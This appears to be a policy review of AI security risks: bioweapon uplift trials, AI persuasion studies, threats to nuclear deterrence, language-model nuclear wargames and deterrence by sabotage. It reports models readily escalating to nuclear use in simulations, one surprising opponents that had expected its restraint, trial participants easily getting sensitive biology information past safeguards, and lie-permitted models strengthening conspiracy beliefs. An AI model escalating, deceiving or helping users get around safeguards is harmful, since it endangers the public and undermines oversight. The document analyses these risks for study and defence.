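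In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled trial comparing novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet. The 57 participants worked on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question, while the novices had ample time. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give.

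Attack-planning studies test something closer to what a terrorist would need. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights asked people with a little scientific training to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group planned with an AI model from the start, one planned without it, and a third planned without it and then used it to revise the plan. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Some of the AI-assisted plans contained instructions as good as an expert's, but the study confirmed a material improvement only for radiological attacks.

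The choice of comparison can make a dangerous model look harmless. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a planning trial, too small for a statistically significant result, that compared the company's new model with Kimi K3, which anyone could already use. This is a reasonable way to estimate what one more release adds. But if every developer compares its model with the previous one, each step may look small while the total help available to an attacker keeps growing. A government should also compare new models with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI.

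### The laboratory trial

The strongest evidence against large uplift comes from a randomised trial by the research group Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). From June to August 2025, 153 novices had eight weeks in a real laboratory to work without human guidance on tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All had internet access, and half also had leading AI models with the safety filters switched off.

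Only four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group got further on average, and for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people in that group reached the step. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial had nine successes in total, too few to measure the effect on completion precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. By pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. So the trial is good evidence against a tenfold increase from the models of the time, but not against a doubling.

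*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the participants' notebooks and chats, weakens the reassurance further. One task began with a choice that people could make entirely on a computer, and the models often gave wrong advice about it. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but only 29 had used an approach that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. If all 60 people who got as far as requesting materials had received good advice and succeeded at the same rate, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

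Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. The null result therefore shouldn't reassure anyone about current models. A laboratory trial of them could still show that hands-on skill holds novices back, and Reflection says it is in the early stages of running such trials.

### What companies conclude

Before this evidence exists, AI companies have to decide whether to release a model. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used automated tests, two uplift trials and red-teaming, in which experts probe a model to see how much dangerous help it will give. Red-teaming can uncover abilities that a fixed test misses, but without a comparison group it can't show how much help the model adds beyond other sources.

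According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's assessments now focus on whether a model could replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. MCNAIR wants the company to develop new tests for this, run larger human trials and involve independent assessors.

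Amazon and Anthropic tested different models and used different standards of proof, so this doesn't necessarily conflict with Amazon's result. Gupta and colleagues required a statistically significant improvement before they called uplift material, whereas Anthropic can apply safeguards without that proof. Anthropic's approach is more sensible for a rare attack that could kill thousands, because waiting for a significant result leaves the model unprotected in the meantime. But it also makes a company's decision to add safeguards weaker evidence of real uplift than a trial would be.

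Focusing on novices may also be a mistake. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases of concern that Anthropic disclosed in September, and the users in all of them were scientists. Anthropic blocked these users, and Gounder points out that no law required it to.

### Bottlenecks and defences

A biological weapon has to be physically made, so an attacker still needs materials, equipment and enough skill to recover when something goes wrong. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that scientists use AI heavily but benefit less from it in physical experiments. But Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) warn in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* against relying on attackers' inexperience for protection, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

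Developers can refuse dangerous requests or limit what a model will discuss. Claude Fable 5 passes a broad range of biology questions to a weaker model, which thezvi complains about in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. But in the trial by Zhang and colleagues, which used 2025 models, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Specialised biological models are often even easier to obtain. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 leading tools, which found that 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

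DNA synthesis is a useful point for checks because it turns a digital design into a physical molecule. Suppliers can screen both orders and customers. Much of this screening looks for similarity to known hazards, so it is less reliable against new designs, and benchtop DNA synthesisers may allow users to bypass suppliers. Disease surveillance and rapid production of treatments also provide a defence, whoever the attacker is, and would help in a natural outbreak. However, Generous and colleagues note that governments have been very reluctant to pay for protection against threats that may never materialise.

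Several imperfect defences can together stop most attempts. If five independent defences each stopped half of the attempts that reached it, one in 32 would get through. Defences are rarely independent, though, and an insider might get past several at once.

### Why a few more attackers can matter so much

Expected harm depends on how many actors are capable of an attack and how willing they are to try, as well as on their skill:

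$$E = \sum_i N_i\, a_i\, s_i\, H$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of capable actors of type $i$, $a_i$ is the chance that each attempts an attack in a given year, $s_i$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $H$ is the number of deaths from a successful attack. All the figures below are invented, including the value of 10,000 for $H$.

| Case | Capable actors | Chance of an attempt per year | Chance of success | Expected deaths per year |
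|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2,000 expert teams | 0.001% | 10% | 20 |
| AI triples the experts' success rate | 2,000 expert teams | 0.001% | 30% | 60 |
| AI instead makes 20 violent groups capable | 2,000 expert teams | 0.001% | 10% | 20 |
| | plus 20 violent groups | 5% | 1% | plus 100, for a total of 120 |

Tripling the experts' success rate adds 40 expected deaths a year, while adding 20 groups adds 100. The new groups increase the number of capable actors by only 1%, and each of their attempts is a tenth as likely to succeed as an expert's, but they add more deaths because they want to carry out an attack and almost none of the experts do. If each new group had a 2% chance of trying each year, the two changes would be equally bad. Below 2%, the experts' higher success rate would add more deaths. An assessor therefore needs test scores and intelligence about actors' intentions.

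### Persuasion in experiments

The strongest evidence that AI persuades better than people comes from four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured people's agreement with British policy proposals on a scale of 0 to 100. They compared how far a conversation moved that agreement with the effect of a non-political chat.

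| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI also raised more money for charity than professional canvassers did. Compared with a non-political chat, it increased the average donation out of a £1 bonus by about 21 pence, while the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence. The AI seems to have been more persuasive mainly because it supplied more information. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.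 The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion well, whether or not the claims were true.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Other experiments also show that a direct conversation or message can persuade people. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found in surveys of 19,145 people that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that models permitted to lie could strengthen as well as weaken belief in a conspiracy theory, though later corrections reversed the increase in belief.

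Covert persuasion was much less effective. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three chatbots. One quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two were unmodified, but one was followed by a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the one open conversation moved it by 21. These points are not the same as Hackenburg's because they refer to a yes-or-no question.

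The two studies are compatible. Hackenburg and colleagues tested the effect of political arguments lasting a median of 14 minutes, which few people will sit through outside a paid study, while the covert chatbot could try to persuade people only when its subject came up.

### What persuasion could do to a state

In a survey of national security practitioners by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 51% put automated disinformation among the top three threats from advanced AI. However, *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has carried over to the real world.

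A campaign's effect on national opinion depends on how many people it reaches, as a rough calculation with invented reach figures shows. If a foreign campaign drew 2% of a country's adults into one open conversation each, and moved their opinions by an average of 21 points, national opinion would move by 0.42 points. A covert campaign that reached 30% of adults for eight weeks, and moved their opinions by an average of 1 point, would move national opinion by 0.3 points. Either shift could swing a very close referendum, but neither would turn a country against its government or its allies. Because persuasion fades, the campaign would also have to come shortly before the vote.

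Neither experiment measured trust in government, willingness to fight or support for an alliance, and these attitudes may be harder to shift than views on a single policy. A weak actor would also struggle to get a chatbot into 30% of a country's homes. The company behind a popular chatbot, or a government that can give that company orders, could do this much more easily. A state whose allies depend on a rival's AI should worry more about that supplier than about small groups.

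Small groups have more to gain from persuading a few people. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) cites reports of extremists using AI to expand recruitment and of state-linked actors using it to build false identities and get hired by Western companies. If a campaign contacted a million people and recruited one in 100,000, no opinion poll would detect the change, but the group would have ten new members. If one of them worked in a laboratory, the group might gain practical skills it couldn't get from a model.

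## Testing whether nuclear deterrence survives a gap in AI capability

A state that leads in AI by six to nine months probably can't use that lead to disarm a large nuclear power. The satellites, underwater drones and interceptors needed for such an attack would take years to build, and the other side could take countermeasures in the meantime. The more immediate danger is that a state afraid of losing its nuclear forces will keep them ready to fire at short notice, so a false alarm could start a war.

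Nuclear weapons limit what any other advantage can achieve. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND volume, the political scientist James Fearon points out that North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. A lead in AI would weaken that security only if the leading state could destroy those forces or stop them from reaching their targets.

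### What an attacker would have to do

For a state to retaliate after a first strike, some of its weapons must escape destruction by hiding or moving, their crews must receive orders, and the weapons must get past the attacker's defences. The number of warheads that land is roughly

$$L = W(1-d)(1-m)$$

where $W$ is the number the state starts with, $d$ is the share that the attacker destroys or cuts off from orders, and $m$ is the share of the rest that its defences stop. China has about 600 warheads. If an attacker disabled 95% of them and stopped 90% of the remainder, three would still land. If it managed 99% at both stages, the expected number would fall to 0.06.

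*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that cost, not physics, has kept such results out of reach. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. Fearon replies that a threatened state has many ways to respond, even without advanced AI of its own.

### Submarines

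Missile submarines rely on staying hidden, and Pimpale describes three ways to find and track them. Radar satellites can sometimes see the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Satellites with lasers could detect even a stationary submarine, down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Both methods give only temporary positions, so the attacker would also need underwater drones to follow each submarine.

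Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI illustrate how soon this could become a problem. If by 2030 AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before, then by 2040 it would reach the level otherwise expected in 2130. The last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have made its first deployment, but undersea sensing would already be 50 years ahead of the level otherwise expected when that submarine retires.

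Those dates imply that the last boat retires around 2080. A smaller acceleration would still matter, since sensing would reach its expected 2080 level by 2040 at five times the old rate and by 2055 at twice the old rate. But tenfold is an illustration and is probably too high for research that needs trials at sea. To make the whole process ten times faster, AI would have to take over at least 90% of the work, even if it did that work instantly. Scientific progress would also help engineers design quieter submarines.

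An attacker has to destroy every boat, and a single one can carry enough warheads to devastate a country. If a state has five submarines at sea, and the attacker finds and destroys each with independent probability $p$, the chance that at least one survives is

$$1 - p^5$$

The risk is 41% when $p$ is 0.9 and 5% when $p$ is 0.99. To cut it to 1%, the attacker would need a success rate of 99.8% against each boat.

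The weak assumption is independence. Five boats of the same design, hiding in the same way, are likely to become visible together. Suppose that a new sensor has a 90% chance of exposing the whole fleet and a 10% chance of failing completely. Each boat's chance of survival is still 10%, but the overall result is very different:

| | Independent chances | One sensor decides for all |
|---|---|---|
| At least one boat survives | 41% | 10% |
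| All five survive | 0.001% | 10% |
| Average number of survivors | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a fleet's submarines all share a weakness, retaliation becomes much less likely, but an attacker that misjudges its sensor faces the whole fleet. A state can protect itself by concealing its nuclear forces in several ways, so that one discovery doesn't expose them all. Britain has less of this protection than Russia or China because it carries all its nuclear weapons on submarines, usually with one on patrol.

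### Mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks. In peacetime these trucks mostly sit in garrisons at known positions, which is one reason Pimpale's longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, treats a surprise attack in peacetime as the most feasible kind of strike.

Once the truck-mounted launchers disperse, the attacker's information about their locations quickly goes out of date. A launcher moving at 60 km/h can be anywhere within 10 km after ten minutes, an area of 314 square kilometres. After 40 minutes the area grows to about 5,000 square kilometres, though roads and terrain rule out much of it. A large group of radar satellites could shorten the time between sightings, and AI could sort through the images.

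Defenders can respond with tunnels and decoys, which Pimpale accepts they could build fairly quickly. If each of 60 launchers had nine decoys that an attacker couldn't tell from the real one, the attacker would need 600 warheads to target them all, as many as China has in total. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly argues that an attacker that knows only roughly where a submarine is must fire many warheads into empty ocean. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point suggests that AI could also help defenders, through underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine and false images inserted into a rival's satellite feed.

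### Missile defence

Missile defence has usually been a losing investment because an interceptor costs more than the missile it stops. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million, defence would be cheaper than attack.

But the example requires the price of an interceptor to fall a hundredfold, while Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold fall, which would make the two weapons cost the same. His evidence for even a tenfold fall is thin. At two American rocket companies, research takes 28% to 48% of spending and administration 21% to 22%. If AI did both for nothing, total costs would fall by only about half to two-thirds. For a tenfold fall, AI would also have to remove two-thirds to four-fifths of production costs. Some of that saving is possible, because production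 includes much engineering and the makers of specialised parts charge far more than the materials cost.

Current missile defences are far too small to stop a large surviving force. The United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of success. If it fired four at each incoming missile, it could engage only 11 missiles, and there would be a 37% chance that at least one got through, assuming the interceptors fail independently. Pimpale estimates that a defence against a large surviving force might need about 100,000 interceptors in space.

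Fearon argues that even a perfect shield against missiles would lead rivals to deliver nuclear weapons by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because of American missile defence. A desperate state could also smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities in advance. Such countermeasures might restore deterrence, but they would be extremely dangerous.

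### Command and warning

A state can save the missiles in its silos by launching them before the attacker's warheads arrive, if its leaders have time to decide. Pimpale estimates that they need at least 15 minutes to assess a warning and order a response, while missiles from a submarine near the coast could arrive in under 10. He doubts that AI could simply hack a launch system, but thinks it could find flaws that let an attacker delay warnings or make leaders distrust them.

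Fearon expects states to isolate these systems more strictly from other networks and to protect radio orders with encryption and printed code tables. He adds that disabling communications only gives the attacker time, because crews and engineers would restore them unless a physical attack followed. But stricter isolation can't help a leader who has eight minutes to decide whether a radar reading is real.

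### Would the countermeasures hold?

Both writers accept that an AI lead could improve the odds of a first strike and that the target could respond. They disagree about whether the target could respond fast enough, and Fearon thinks an attacker could never be confident enough to strike first.

Pimpale estimates that a state would need two to five years to prepare a disarming strike after gaining a sufficient lead in AI, and could adapt faster than its target throughout. But he puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. With a lead that short, China would have equally good AI long before the United States finished its satellites and interceptors. Thousands of launches would also be hard to hide. Pimpale's scenario would require the lead to grow to several years, perhaps because AI had greatly accelerated its own development.

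Fearon's best argument is that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike. Such a strike involves thousands of uncertain steps, and any simulation depends on assumptions that no one can test. If a plan had 1,000 essential steps and each independently worked 99.9% of the time, the plan would succeed only 37% of the time. An attacker can build in spare capacity but can't find out in advance whether it is enough.

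The 1980s offer some evidence for each view. According to Pimpale, the United States could then track almost all Soviet missile submarines, and a secret 1983 study concluded that, on generous assumptions, a new missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. So concealment at sea can fail even without AI, but the United States still didn't attack.

Fearon has the stronger case about large arsenals over the next several years. But his conclusion applies to states that arrange their forces well and respond in time, and North Korea or Pakistan may not manage either. The Modern War Institute notes that AI-based tracking could also spread to South Korea, which has no nuclear weapons but already plans to strike the North's forces with conventional ones. So a small arsenal could become vulnerable even if its owner keeps up with both AI superpowers.

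### Secrets that AI could infer

AI may also help an attacker find nuclear forces by combining clues that reveal little separately, such as commercial satellite images, supply contracts and posts by sailors' families. Suppose a submarine could be in any of 1,000 patrol areas, and each clue rules out half of the remaining areas. Ten independent clues would leave about one area. Real clues overlap, go out of date and may be false, so they would narrow the search much less.

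Randomness is a good defence against prediction by AI. Fearon notes that if a general makes a choice by tossing a coin in private, AI cannot predict it, at least until the order goes out. A navy that picked patrol routes this way would leave no pattern to discover. It's much harder to randomise the location of a base or the date of a major refit. Randomness also doesn't protect technical secrets, which a rival's AI may rediscover.

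### How fear alone raises the risk

A state doesn't have to be vulnerable to act as if it were. Suppose that its leaders receive a warning that has probability $q$ of being real. If $V$ is what they lose by waiting when the attack is real, and $M$ is the cost of starting a nuclear war by mistake, launching at once looks better than waiting when

$$q > \frac{M}{M+V}$$

In this example, $M$ is 99. If the state's forces would survive an attack, it loses little by waiting, and with $V = 1$ its leaders should be 99% sure before launching. If they believe they would lose most of their forces by waiting, and $V$ is 50, the threshold falls to 66%. The belief lowers the threshold whether or not the rival can carry out the attack.

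Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely but accepts that mutual fear in a severe crisis is a more serious risk. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung likewise warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that unjustified worries could make states "quick on the trigger". Pimpale expects the effects to begin before anyone has built the weapons, as governments expand arsenals, rely more on launch on warning and consider attacking a rival's AI industry. American fears of a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" in the 1950s are a precedent. Both gaps were imaginary, but the fears contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026).

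Uncertainty can also restrain an attacker. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, cites Edward Geist's argument that AI may serve as a "fog of war machine", improving deception so much that no one can trust a picture of the enemy's forces. This would discourage a deliberate first strike, but it could make accidental war more likely if leaders stopped trusting their own warning systems.

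The choice of countermeasure therefore matters. Keeping more submarines at sea or building more decoys lowers $V$ and gives leaders time. Launch on warning protects the same missiles but removes that time. Sending mobile launchers out of their garrisons makes them safer, but in a crisis a rival may read it as preparation for an attack.

### AI advice in a crisis

AI Frontiers argues that no leader would give a nuclear decision to a machine or follow its advice against their own judgment. American law calls for human control, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in 2024 that AI should never have authority to launch, and a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. This is good evidence that humans will keep control of the final order. Russia and North Korea may be exceptions. Russia reportedly keeps Perimeter, a partly automatic Soviet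 system for retaliating if an attack cuts off the leadership, and North Korea announced in 2022 that a threat to its command system would trigger a strike "automatically and immediately".

AI can influence a decision well before the final order. It may help to judge whether a warning is real, summarise intelligence or draft the options that a president sees. The Modern War Institute cites Herbert Lin of Stanford University, who points out that it is often unclear whether promises to keep a human "in the loop" cover early warning. With less than ten minutes to decide, a leader has little chance to question an AI's assessment and may depend on it without having chosen to.

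### Simulated crises between language models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how language models behave as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that made them more severe than the model intended.

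At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. This is the source of the widely reported figure of 95%. The rates for individual models were lower:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
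| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2's figure for all-out war comes from two cases in which the accident rule escalated a lesser action to that level. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent reduced its level of force only 25% of the time.

Adding a deadline to the game raised the share of games in which GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons from 17% to 100%. It won 75% of its games with a deadline, after losing every game against another model without one. Its opponents had predicted restraint based on its record, and Gemini did so twice just before a massive strike. AI that predicts a rival's intentions from past behaviour may therefore be unreliable once the rival's situation changes.

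The games are weak evidence about real leaders. A side gained territory by acting more forcefully than its opponent and won if it gained enough, so the rules rewarded escalation. One of the two leaders was described as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. The deadline games also used different crises from the others, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. No humans played the games for comparison, and 21 games are too few to estimate rates precisely. By December 2026 all three companies had released much stronger models, which may behave differently.

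A larger test suggests that the earlier results depended heavily on the test's design. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models single decisions instead of long contests and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8% and 23% of the time. Nearly all of these choices were threats, and no model chose nuclear use in more than 1.9% of its answers.

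The same test gives a stronger reason to distrust AI advice. When the researchers asked a model the same crisis question five times, changing the order of the options each time, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea. Language may matter as well. Jensen and colleagues cite Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. A crisis team that asks once, in one language, could easily mistake a chance answer for one the model would give consistently.

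## Judging threats to attack or sabotage a rival's AI programme

A state that fears what a rival may do with advanced AI could attack the rival's AI programme before it produces a decisive weapon. Some American writers want to make the threat of such an attack the basis of deterrence between the great powers. Threats of cyber attack and covert sabotage are believable, but carrying them out would probably only delay a rival. An attack strong enough to stop a nuclear-armed rival for years could start a war that harmed the attacker more than falling behind would.

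### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work. The rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the AI, and everyone would be in danger if it lost control. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, and a state that expected this would not attempt it. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

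One proposed ladder of responses starts with covert sabotage and moves up through open cyber attacks and physical attacks to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The lower steps give the rival a chance to back down.

A threat to attack or sabotage a rival's AI programme can deter only if states can see how far the rival has got and share an understanding of what would provoke an attack. They must also be able and willing to disable the programme, and able to keep any exchange of attacks from escalating to war.

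Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, compared MAIM with nuclear deterrence on seven points. They found MAIM clearly weaker on four (thresholds, visibility, attribution and mutual understanding) and were uncertain about the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the comparison is partly misplaced. Nuclear deterrence relies on a threat to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on a threat to act first, so it doesn't require forces that survive a first strike. The victim also doesn't need to know who sabotaged it, because the prospect of losing the project can deter by itself. This answers the objections about attribution and surviving a first strike, but not those about thresholds and visibility.

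### Seeing the threshold in time

Hendrycks' main example of a threshold is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do AI research without human involvement. He expects it to last months and thinks rivals would be able to detect it.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that this is the latest possible moment to react. He also doubts that there will be a clear moment, because a developer can automate its research gradually. Claude's estimated share of Anthropic's research, for example, rose from under 1% to about a quarter in six months. A rival would have to decide which percentage justified an attack, and would probably be relying on the company's own estimate. Developers often can't predict what their next model will be able to do, so a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to do better.

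Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put months or years between a recursion, in which AIs take over AI research, and superintelligence, and that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyber attack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive the attack would have to be. That example is only partly helpful, because everyone would notice if the power grid failed, while a data centre may look the same from outside before and after its AIs take over the research.

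Data centres are easier to observe than the work done inside them. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest ones are too big and hot to put underground easily, and outside analysts have estimated the computing power of Huawei's centre at Horinger. But Wildeford and Delaney worry that developers could spread training across many sites or conceal some of them. According to Defense.info, this year's US defence act requires the Pentagon to set up a committee to assess adversaries' AI developments.

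Inspections could reveal breaches that a state would otherwise miss. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of attack to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but Abecassis considers this argument circular because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a breach that it needs inspectors to detect.

### What sabotage could achieve

Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Abecassis therefore expects interference with training to delay a rival's project but not end it. He estimates that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. AI hardware is spread over many sites and run by many operators, who could turn off the power once they noticed an attack.

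In the crisis exercises Abecassis describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both continued to advance, but more slowly. He had not seen espionage, cyber attacks or even missile strikes halt AI development in any exercise. The sample is small, and the results of such games depend on what the players and organisers believe about sabotage.

RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) also doubted, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, that either side could carry out the threat. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates their view that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think an attacker has better options. They describe security at most AI companies as lax and the supply chain for the best chips as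 so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years.

Even effective sabotage might not deter. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state which gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well try. This can be put as a condition. Let $G$ be the value of dominance, $I$ the investment in the project, $s$ the chance that sabotage stops it and $P$ any further punishment that comes with the sabotage. The state goes ahead if

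$$(1-s)G > I + sP$$

With $G = 100$, $I = 10$ and no further punishment, sabotage deters only if it has more than a 90% chance of stopping the project. If the chance is 50%, the punishment has to exceed 80, nearly the value of the prize. Abecassis therefore expects MAIM to shift gradually from deterrence by denial to deterrence by punishment, with attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that won't stop. The state would have to spend money on protection and might choose less risky methods. If it ignored repeated warnings, it would also reveal its intentions. These benefits are real, but they support only the weaker claim that threats can slow a rival and make it more cautious.

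The threat could also speed a rival up. As Mazarr explains, a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could then prevent the attack.

### Willingness and escalation

Attacking a nuclear power's AI industry is dangerous even if the attacker uses no missiles. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a damaging enough cyber attack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

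The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja apply the same words to the pursuit of total dominance, and regard sabotage as self-defence. The self-defence argument is strong if a rival is about to gain dominance, but an attacker would have to know that, and may have only poor evidence.

Hendrycks and Khoja expected norms about AI development and attacks on data centres to change, and to some extent they have. In 2025 critics could still say that training a model was ordinary business and bombing a data centre was unthinkable. *Data Center Warfare* describes Iranian attacks in 2026 that struck three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and another attack a month later that damaged an Oracle centre in Dubai. Iran then declared eighteen technology companies legitimate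 targets. AlterNet's *Ex-Pentagon official warns of national security risks from industry Trump won't regulate* reports that Jason Rathje, a former Pentagon official, cited the bombings as a warning for the United States.

Iran was already at war, however, and wanted to punish American companies and the organisations that use them. It was not trying to stop a frontier model, and the data centres it hit were not in a country with nuclear weapons. The attacks are better evidence about the risk to countries that host foreign companies' data centres. The Emirates and Bahrain became targets partly because American companies had built data centres there.

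In September 2026 an American think tank proposed military strikes on Chinese AI data centres. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated summary on the OECD's incident monitor, reports that critics widely called the idea reckless.

Delaney put numbers on the whole argument in a later review, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (2025). He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is

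$$0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 \approx 25\%$$

The same estimates imply a 17% chance ($0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.4$) that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. So even someone who finds MAIM fairly plausible should expect a considerable risk of a dangerous confrontation. The figures are one analyst's judgment, and Delaney notes that an American government that expected to back down might not race.

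### When an attack would pay

A preventive attack makes sense for the attacker only if

$$p \times q \times L > C$$

where $p$ is the chance that the attack keeps the rival from dominance, $q$ is the chance that the rival would otherwise achieve it, $L$ is what the attacker would then lose and $C$ is the cost of attacking. If $p = 0.5$, $q = 0.3$ and $L = 100$, an attack is worth up to 15.

The pace of AI progress mainly affects $q$ and $L$. As Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI argue, gradual gains give a trailing state little reason to attack, while abrupt gains that bring decisive advantage can make waiting look worse to it than war. The leader can race ahead or agree to keep rough parity, but it wants to keep its lead whether gains are gradual or abrupt, because AI is useful even without a military threat.

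Pruet and colleagues suggest one way steady technical progress could produce a sudden military change. Some plans contain traps, such as a change in supply routes that looks attractive for several moves and then fails. A commander whose AI can look eight moves ahead could set a trap that closes on the seventh, and an opponent whose AI can look only six ahead would fall into it. A small difference in planning ability could therefore decide a campaign.

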